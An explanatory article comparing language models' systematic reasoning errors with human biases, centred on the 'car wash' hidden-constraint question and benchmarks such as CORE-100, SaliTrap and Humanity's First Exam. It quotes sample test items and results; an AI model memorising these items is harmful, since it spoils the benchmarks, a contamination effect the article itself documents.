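# Systematic reasoning errors of language models on practical problems, compared with human errors

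## What a reasoning error is and how models are compared with people

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them for programming, legal drafting, medical questions and ordinary errands. The best models now outperform most people on many hard problems, but they also get some easy practical problems wrong, often in the same way each time. People make recurring errors too, which psychologists have studied for decades. Comparing the two requires some vocabulary from psychology, a rough idea of how a model produces its answers, and a little arithmetic.

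### Reasoning errors and systematic errors

A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion reached by a person or model that had the necessary facts and understood the question as its author meant it. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), which gave Japanese quiz questions to several models, includes the example "How many of the 50 U.S. states have a coastline?" A solver who believes that Vermont touches the sea lacks knowledge. A solver who counts Michigan because the Great Lakes have shores has read the question differently. A solver who could classify every state correctly but still gets the total wrong has made a reasoning error. Each gives only a wrong number, so researchers need follow-up questions or altered versions of the problem to tell the three apart, and even then they dispute which label fits.

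An error is systematic if it recurs in a predictable direction when a problem has certain features. For example, someone who always forgets the service charge when adding up restaurant bills will get a total that is too low every time, whereas careless addition produces totals that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The distinction matters for models because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error, but the evidence is much stronger if twenty runs all go wrong in the same way.

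### Where human errors come from

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people judge probabilities by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". They compared this to the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. Distant objects do look hazier, but relying on this rule makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day. A bias is the predictable error that such a rule produces.

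Tversky and Kahneman first discuss the heuristic of representativeness, or judging by resemblance. When people are told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, they rate him a likely librarian and overlook how many more farmers there are than librarians. People who judge by resemblance also overlook sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students answered that the numbers would be about the same, and only 21 correctly chose the small hospital. The share of boys tends to be further from one half in smaller samples, so the small hospital can expect roughly 55 such days a year and the large one roughly 25. The other two heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* are availability, where people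 judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring, where they start from a number at hand and adjust it.

The economist Herbert Simon started from a different observation, that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described someone who forms an idea of how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. A family looking for a house might set a maximum price, a minimum number of rooms and a part of town, then take the first house that meets all three and miss a better one that comes up for sale a week later.

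Whether satisficing, or settling for the first option that is good enough, counts as an error depends on the situation. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that it is typically inferior when the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When nobody can know them, it can beat far more elaborate methods. Simon insisted that limited rationality is not irrationality, whereas Tversky and Kahneman judged people by the rules of probability and counted departures from those rules as bias. The same disagreement applies to models, because stopping at the first plausible answer is sensible on most questions but a mistake when some detail makes that answer wrong.

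Memory and attention limit people in a more mechanical way. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, points out that anyone can repeat a five-word sentence one second after hearing it, but most people can't repeat a long, convoluted one. In Oberauer's experiments, people made more errors on longer word lists, mostly because they mixed up words on the list, and they seldom produced words from outside it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment on attention in which many pedestrians failed to notice a clown riding a unicycle near their path, especially if they were talking on a mobile phone.

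### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, facts and many patterns of argument, because all of these help to predict text. To write an answer, the software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

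A model at this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore post-train it by showing it examples of good answers and by having people rate alternative answers, so that further training can favour the kind raters prefer. Both stages of training can pass on human mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of published research, traces some of the models' biases to errors in the original text and some to biased raters. It attributes others to the design of the network, which would produce them whatever the text contained.

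A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The steps help because a model does a limited amount of computation per token, and theoretical work shows that many problems with several dependent steps cannot be solved in a single pass through the model. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), the extra training typically combines worked examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers in formal fields, where software can check them. This method suits mathematics well, but software can seldom check answers to questions about errands or patients.

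Song and colleagues classify the failures reported in the literature both by kind of reasoning and by kind of failure. Embodied reasoning concerns action in a physical environment, such as planning a robot's movements. Non-embodied reasoning is either informal (everyday and social judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics, code). Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to one domain. Robustness problems appear when a trivial change alters the answer, as when a model switches its choice after someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question. The categories overlap; for example, the survey classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also cause robustness problems. Its definition of a failure also covers plain factual mistakes.

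The survey collects failures and does not estimate how often they occur. It acknowledges that the literature, and therefore its own coverage, may over-represent some types, so a count of the entries would mainly reflect what researchers had chosen to study. The entries can also become outdated. OpenAI's GPT-3 largely failed tests of inferring what another person believes, while the company's later models GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard ones. Small changes to the problems can still cause these later models to answer incorrectly.

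### Four levels of comparison

Overall accuracy is the least detailed way to compare a model with people. On the 3,968 quiz questions that Sugiura and colleagues collected, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 95.0% correctly and human players 41.6%. The gap is less impressive than it looks because players could buzz in before the question had finished. When GPT-4o received only the first quarter of each question, its score fell to 44.2%.

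Item difficulty, meaning how often a group gets a particular problem wrong, is more informative. In one question, players had to name the portable light, used in camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o frequently got it wrong despite its 95% accuracy overall. Across the whole set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.6% on answers with their own Wikipedia article to 87.3% on answers without one, while human accuracy fell only from 41.9% to 40.5%. Because the questions mostly test knowledge, these results show that difficulty can differ between people and models, but not that their reasoning differs.

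The wrong answer itself is a third source of evidence. GPT-4o answered the lantern question with "torch", a word taken from the question. A person who got it wrong might have answered "headlamp", which would point to a different cause, but an accuracy table would mark both answers as wrong.

The most demanding comparison changes one fact in a problem and checks whether the answer changes with it. Researchers call the two versions a minimal pair when the change also alters the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on people. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. One group was told that the 100 included 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of (0.7/0.3)²,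 or 5.44, but the two groups gave essentially the same estimates. When they had no sketch, participants correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3, so they knew the proportions and how to use them. The error would have been much less clear from a single version of the problem.

Accuracy leaves out a lot, even when two scores match. In this invented example, a person named Ana and two models answer the same ten questions.

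| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Model X | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Model Y | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 80% |

Model X misses exactly the questions that Ana misses, and Model Y misses none of them. Cohen's kappa puts a number on the difference. It measures agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

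kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Ana and Model X agree on all ten questions, so their observed agreement is 1. Ana and Model Y are both right on six questions and both wrong on none, so theirs is 0.6. Two solvers with unrelated errors and scores of 80% would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 1 for Ana and Model X, and (0.6 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25 for Ana and Model Y, the lowest value possible at these scores. A third model that also scored 80% and shared one of Ana's two errors would have a kappa of 0.375 with her.

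Raw agreement is a misleading measure of shared errors because accurate solvers agree on most items anyway. Two solvers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of items even if they have no error in common (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021), and would agree on 90.5% if their errors were independent. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to compare people with image-recognition networks on altered pictures. The networks' errors were more similar to one another than people's errors were, but agreement between networks and people was close to chance in two of three experiments. A high kappa does not prove that two solvers work the same way, since different methods can fail on the same items. Kappa can also be used to compare two models, and models that share errors are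 poor at checking each other's answers.

Kappa has weaknesses that matter for small human studies. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the human–machine difference in an influential earlier benchmark. Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If a model scores 98% and people score 70%, kappa cannot rise above about 0.09, and if one solver is perfect, it is always zero. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend items that people get right about half the time. Kappa also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so Ana and Model X could have given different wrong answers to question 3 and still had a kappa of 1.

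### Competence, performance and fair tests

A wrong answer may also come from the conditions of the test. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, separate competence (what a system is capable of) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a method from research on infants and animals, which is to remove the obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at objects that appear to float, which suggests they expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried teaching one sign language. It still did not learn the grammar, which made a real difference in capacity between chimpanzees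 and humans more likely.

Giving models examples of the task has reversed at least one comparison with people. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues found people better than models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

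Some models solve letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet but do worse in a shuffled one. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, a separate skill at which the models were poor. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about what the puzzle measures. Researchers could explain away every failure like this, so the defence is convincing only if the error disappears once the model has help with counting. Someone about to act on an answer still needs the model to perform well, whatever the cause of the error.

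Tools and time limits can bias a comparison just as easily as instructions can. Some of the human results used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) came from participants who had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) limited people to pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, to match models working without tools. In *PaperBench* (2025), where the task was to replicate AI research papers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 led in the early hours, but people overtook it after 24 hours of work.

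A human baseline, meaning people's results on the same problems, is hard to interpret without knowing how those people were tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, how much time they were given, and where their test differed from the model's.

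## The car wash question and other problems with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that an answer must meet to achieve the asker's goal. The question needs no specialist knowledge and, unlike the altered versions of well-known puzzles that also mislead models, does not closely resemble a famous question with a different answer.

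### 53 models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had 53 models answer the question by choosing "walk" or "drive" and giving a reason. On a single run, 11 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right on some runs, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. The error was systematic, and the usual reason given for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

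Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, which sells access to many models through one service, and the article ends by recommending the kind of product Opper sells. But anyone can repeat the test, and Opper published the data from every run.

For a human baseline, Opper used Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements through short optional surveys in mobile apps. People answer the surveys instead of watching an advertisement, and they earn nothing for a correct answer. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think". Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% said drive. Seven of the 53 models did better.

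The 28.5% who said walk did not necessarily reason badly. The result would have been the same if 57% of the participants had pressed a button at random and everyone else had answered correctly. Some people may also have assumed, for example, that the car was already at the car wash, since anyone who seriously asks the question presumably has some reason to consider walking. Rapidata's participants gave no reasons, so the baseline can't separate these cases from reasoning errors. It shows how often people in a hurry pick the wrong button, but not how many people can't work out that the car has to be at the car wash.

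Few of the reasons the models gave suggest an unusual reading of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose walking each time.

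In Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car*, which included newer models and gave each one vote, models chose walking by 36 votes to 13. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 chose driving, but Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right ten times out of ten in February, chose walking. Three of the 13 models that chose driving cited convenience and never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. In another poll by Opper, Sonar Pro answered correctly while citing articles about the car wash test. By then, a correct answer to this question was weak evidence of how a model handles similar ones.

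### How distance and the constraint combine

A model could get the car wash wrong because it never takes the car into account, or because it does and distance outweighs it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these possibilities with seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run them. Researchers can then read off the exact probability of each answer without sampling any text. The score they used was

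s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Li and colleagues computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a coffee shop. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense if it is near.

For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. If the need to have the car at the car wash determined the answer, Li and colleagues would expect the car wash score to be flat and below zero at every distance. If that need were only one consideration weighed against distance, the car wash curve would have the same falling shape as the coffee curve but lie lower. They found this second pattern in all seven models. Across the models, the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve averaged 2.0 to 10.1 points lower.

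Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash 10 metres away it scored 4.9, or about 134 to 1. The need to bring the car cut the odds by a factor of 33, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It switched to driving only somewhere between one and two kilometres.

Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on all six, but its curve also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was already weak, at only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make its car wash score negative, which correctly favours driving. A test with only the car wash question would have suggested that this was the only model that understood the problem. In Wunderlich's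 test, with a slightly different wording and a written reason, the same model was right in one of ten runs.

A model can choose correctly even when its curves with and without the constraint have the same shape. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not do the job, the two curves again rose and fell together, but the shift between them was large enough that five of six models made the right choice at every price. A shifted curve does predict that a strong enough cue can produce a wrong answer, whereas no distance could do so if the line were flat and below zero. The method also forces an immediate answer, so it provides little evidence about what a reasoning model would conclude after writing out its steps.

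### Beyond the car wash

To find out how widely such errors occur, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts that they ran on 14 models. Each scenario sets a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against one of five kinds of hidden constraint:

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot |
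| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour |

The models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios in which the constraint applied. They did worst on the presence scenarios, where accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other four kinds. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on presence. Accuracy also fell as cues got stronger, as the distance curves would suggest. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios with three strengths of cue, and accuracy was 84.3% with the weak cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 70.0% with the strong one.

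These figures have the same weakness as the car wash question. The constraint applied in all 142 of those scenarios, so a model that always chose the more cautious or laborious option would have got them all right.

### Selectivity

The remedy is to ask each question twice, with and without the constraint. In the version without it, the errand could be to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the car can stay at home and walking is the better choice. A model that answers "drive" to both versions has not responded to the constraint.

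Li and colleagues define two probabilities. Let pA be the probability that the model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, which comes to (1 + S)/2.

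A model that always answers "drive" is right every time on the ordinary car wash question, so pA = 1 and it scores 100% on a conventional test. It also answers "drive" every time on the gift card question, so pR = 1. Its selectivity is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that always answers "walk" or one that picks at random. A model that answered "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card would have a selectivity of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 100%.

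A model can miss a constraint that applies (at a rate of 1 − pA) or act as if a constraint applied when it does not (over-activation, at a rate of pR). Conventional accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between these rates, (pR − (1 − pA))/2, so it overstates the performance of any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

HOB did not contain reliable minimal pairs. Its rewritten versions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 that Li and colleagues checked met their standard for a minimal pair. The grading also depended on what the grader was told. In a separate check, they had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it which constraint each scenario had been written to test. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that constraint no longer applied. When they gave it only the question,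 the correct answer and the response, its grades agreed with the recorded choice in all 480 cases.

### One hundred pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry, and the sensible choice reverses. They began with 141 candidate scenarios, drafted with the help of a language model. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators chose the better action for each version, and could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither". A pair entered the set only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and two further checkers confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized the set before showing any items to the models they tested.

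In July 2026 they ran ten models on the pairs, seven times per version, with a choice between two labelled options.

| | Constraint applies: right choice (pA) | Constraint removed: over-activation (pR) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 92.1% |
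| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 70.5% |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so conventional accuracy overstated the performance of all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which would put it first on a conventional test, but it ranks fourth here. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually gave the constrained answer to both versions. GPT-5.4's conventional accuracy was 92%, 11 points higher than its balanced accuracy.

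A fresh group of people would probably score below the human figure of 0.867, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs and dropped those on which people disagreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is well within the margin of error. The raters' 96% when the constraint applied is still far above the 71.5% that Rapidata found for the car wash question, but the questions and conditions differed. Li and colleagues trained their raters, paid them 35 dollars an hour and let them say that a question had no clear answer. People over-applied constraints too, in about one rating in ten, even after the disputed pairs were removed.

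The models missed presence constraints more often than other kinds, but over-activation was about equally common for all kinds. Pooled over the ten models, pA was 0.73 on the presence pairs and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the rest. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to one's car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. There were only 16 presence pairs, and results on them varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout was right in 28% of its answers and GPT-5.4 in 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

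Those last two models still answered "walk" in Opper's later poll, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which had both scored 96% on the presence pairs. The poll used different instructions and recorded one answer per model, and nobody has tested which difference mattered. Evidently, a model can handle even this simple constraint in one set-up and fail in another.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

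Sonnet 4.5's remark about automatic washes raises the possibility that models sometimes detect a constraint but answer without using it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined this with SaliTrap, a benchmark published in July 2026. Its 1,145 items ask for a plan or a calculation that rests on an impossible premise. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in an open funnel, and what the trips cost. Others ask about paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, or starting to study in two days to raise the mark on an exam that has already been graded. A correct answer points out the impossibility instead of giving the plan or calculation.

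Wu and colleagues selected the items because they elicit failures. A pool of four strong models attempted each candidate question. If the model attempting it missed the hidden problem and the wording sounded natural, the question could go into the benchmark. If the model noticed the problem, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. Wu and colleagues point out that the resulting scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Comparisons between models also need care, because all four models in the pool were among the 12 tested later. Wu and colleagues report no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would start counting trips with the funnel.

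The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of items, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30%. Some models pointed out the impossibility and still supplied the plan. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44.0% of items, Kimi-K2 in 42.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13.2%. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility and declined in another 27.1%. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap, but that calculation leaves out all the answers in which it recognised the trap and declined.

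Wu and colleagues then returned to the cases in which four models had noticed the trap but still complied. They asked those models about the impossible premise alone, without the costs, distances and deadlines. The models correctly identified the problem in 90.1% to 96.5% of the new answers. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it.

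The conclusion is plausible for these cases but goes slightly beyond the evidence. Wu and colleagues retested only answers in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it is not very surprising that the models could identify it again. The retest left out the answers in which a model had shown no sign of noticing anything, where missing knowledge would be most likely. Every premise in the retest was also impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored 100%, just as a model that always says to drive gets full marks on the car wash question.

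In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested whether two open-weight models internally represent an unstated constraint. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell prompts with a hidden constraint from prompts without one. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran each model on a prompt that stated the constraint, copied some of the resulting internal numbers into a run where the constraint was unstated, and measured the change in the answer. Copying the numbers multiplied Qwen3-14B's odds of making the right choice by about 600 but hardly changed GPT-OSS-20B's.

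Li, Krishnan and Padman take this as evidence that models represent the constraint but fail to use it in the decision. But their items predate the validated pairs, and if the two kinds of prompt differed in wording, the probe could have learned to recognise the wording rather than the constraint. The copying experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the answer, though in only one of the two models.

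### Whether better prompts fix the error

A reminder should help a model that has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. Wu and colleagues placed a short instruction before every SaliTrap item, telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were adequate for the task. GLM-5.1's rate of avoiding the trap rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other instructions produced smaller gains of 18 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can correct much of the problem.

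Jo's study, which used only the car wash question, found an even larger effect. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 runs. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result, a scheme from job-interview training called STAR, raised the score to 17 out of 20. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked, without STAR, raised it only to 6. Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step, because the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in all three wrong ones. That step may have caused the improvement, but a model that was already going to answer correctly would probably also describe the task that way.

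The fix mostly failed when it was used in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same STAR instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. With the STAR prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the longer prompt, it was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". In one trial, the model began its answer with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps and concluded that the car had to be driven there.

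Jo's explanation is that the model committed to an answer before it reasoned. The example is consistent with this, since a model generates each word based on the words already written. But the two prompts differed in dozens of ways, and Jo did not separately test whether the order of answer and reasoning mattered. The second study also did not run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it does not show how much of the perfect score was due to the newer model.

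None of these experiments included a version without the constraint. A model that called every plan impossible would have scored 100% on SaliTrap, and one that always recommended driving would have scored 20 out of 20 in Jo's experiment. Scores did improve on the questions asked, but the improvement could come from better reasoning or from more caution.

Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1), using both versions of their 100 pairs. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, and to break the goal down into steps or resources. The researchers preregistered all 12 comparisons with the models' ordinary performance, meaning that they fixed the analysis in advance. After a correction for running 12 tests, only one comparison showed an improvement. Breaking down the goal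 raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. The estimated effect was negative in six of the 12 comparisons.

Some of these models had little room to improve because they started with high scores, but that does not explain the result for GPT-5.4. When a constraint applied, GPT-5.4 made no errors on four of the five kinds, but it was wrong more than half the time on the fifth, presence pairs. Each of the three instructions raised its overall accuracy on these versions by only 0.4 percentage points, so they barely reduced its car-wash errors. Listing conditions also made it over-apply constraints in another 4.9% of answers, which a conventional test would not have recorded.

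A fourth instruction shows how large this side effect can be. Li and colleagues asked the models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and to check whether their answer would still work. They kept this prompt out of the main analysis because it hints at the contrast they were measuring. With it, DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed on problems where the constraint applied, but its over-activation rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

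Aggregate scores can also hide which questions an instruction helped with. Llama 4 Scout got 51.2% of all 500 HOB prompts right on every run, and 57.8% when it was told to list conditions. On the prompts where a hidden constraint applied, the instruction lowered this share from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from prompts where the constraint was absent, which HOB's grading handled least reliably.

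Li, Krishnan and Padman report much greater harm from prompting. Across 40 combinations of model and instruction on their earlier items, the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint widened by 28 to 65 percentage points. On the validated pairs, the three ordinary instructions changed over-activation by no more than 5 points. The results from the validated pairs are more trustworthy because simple software read each choice directly and the two items in each pair differed in a single fact. They suggest that these instructions usually have little effect.

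The paired results don't rule out that prompting can work, because Li and colleagues tested one wording of each instruction on four models and did not test STAR or the instructions from SaliTrap. A fair test of SaliTrap's best prompt would pair each impossible task with a feasible one and check that the model solves the feasible one. For example, if the worker had a bucket instead of a funnel, the model should calculate the number of trips.

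Stating the constraint helps models that tend to miss it. Li and colleagues added a relevant clause to each scenario, such as one saying that the couch is too heavy to carry, and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause about the colour of the couch's cover. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. However, to add such a clause, a person must already have worked out which condition matters, which is the part of the reasoning that the model was missing.

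## Elementary tasks that most people solve in about a minute

The car wash question tests for one kind of oversight. In November 2026, researchers at Google, including Google DeepMind, released *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 prompts covering 20 kinds of elementary task, such as counting objects in a picture, sorting a list or following a formatting rule. In one prompt, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam measures reliability, meaning whether a model answers correctly every time across repeated runs and small changes to the task.

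### How the researchers chose the tasks

The researchers started from model failures that people had shared on social media, identified the skills involved, and wrote new "seed" prompts that each tested a single skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising if a leading model got it wrong. Five models attempted each seed four times, and the researchers kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed.

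They then wrote variants of each seed that changed names, the order of clauses or the look of a picture but kept the task equally hard. In the neon-sign family, for example, one variant asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of seven.

Four people attempted each of 315 seed prompts, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped the 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved, then another 115 for defects such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. They grouped each of the remaining 136 seeds with three variants to make a family of four prompts. People answered 90.8% correctly on these 136 seeds, and their median time was one minute on the 86 that all four people solved.

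As with SaliTrap, scores on prompts chosen this way don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Developers released 16 of the 18 tested models after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the researchers didn't choose prompts to defeat those models. The prompts still target the weaknesses of their predecessors, however. The seven-model panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If models from the same developer share weaknesses, this would have given OpenAI's newer models an advantage.

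### Counting one success or requiring every success

Most tests report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. Two other measures consider several attempts at the same prompt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. The researchers ran each prompt six times and calculated what would happen if someone drew four of the six runs at random. If c of the six runs were correct, then

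pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of the runs include at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

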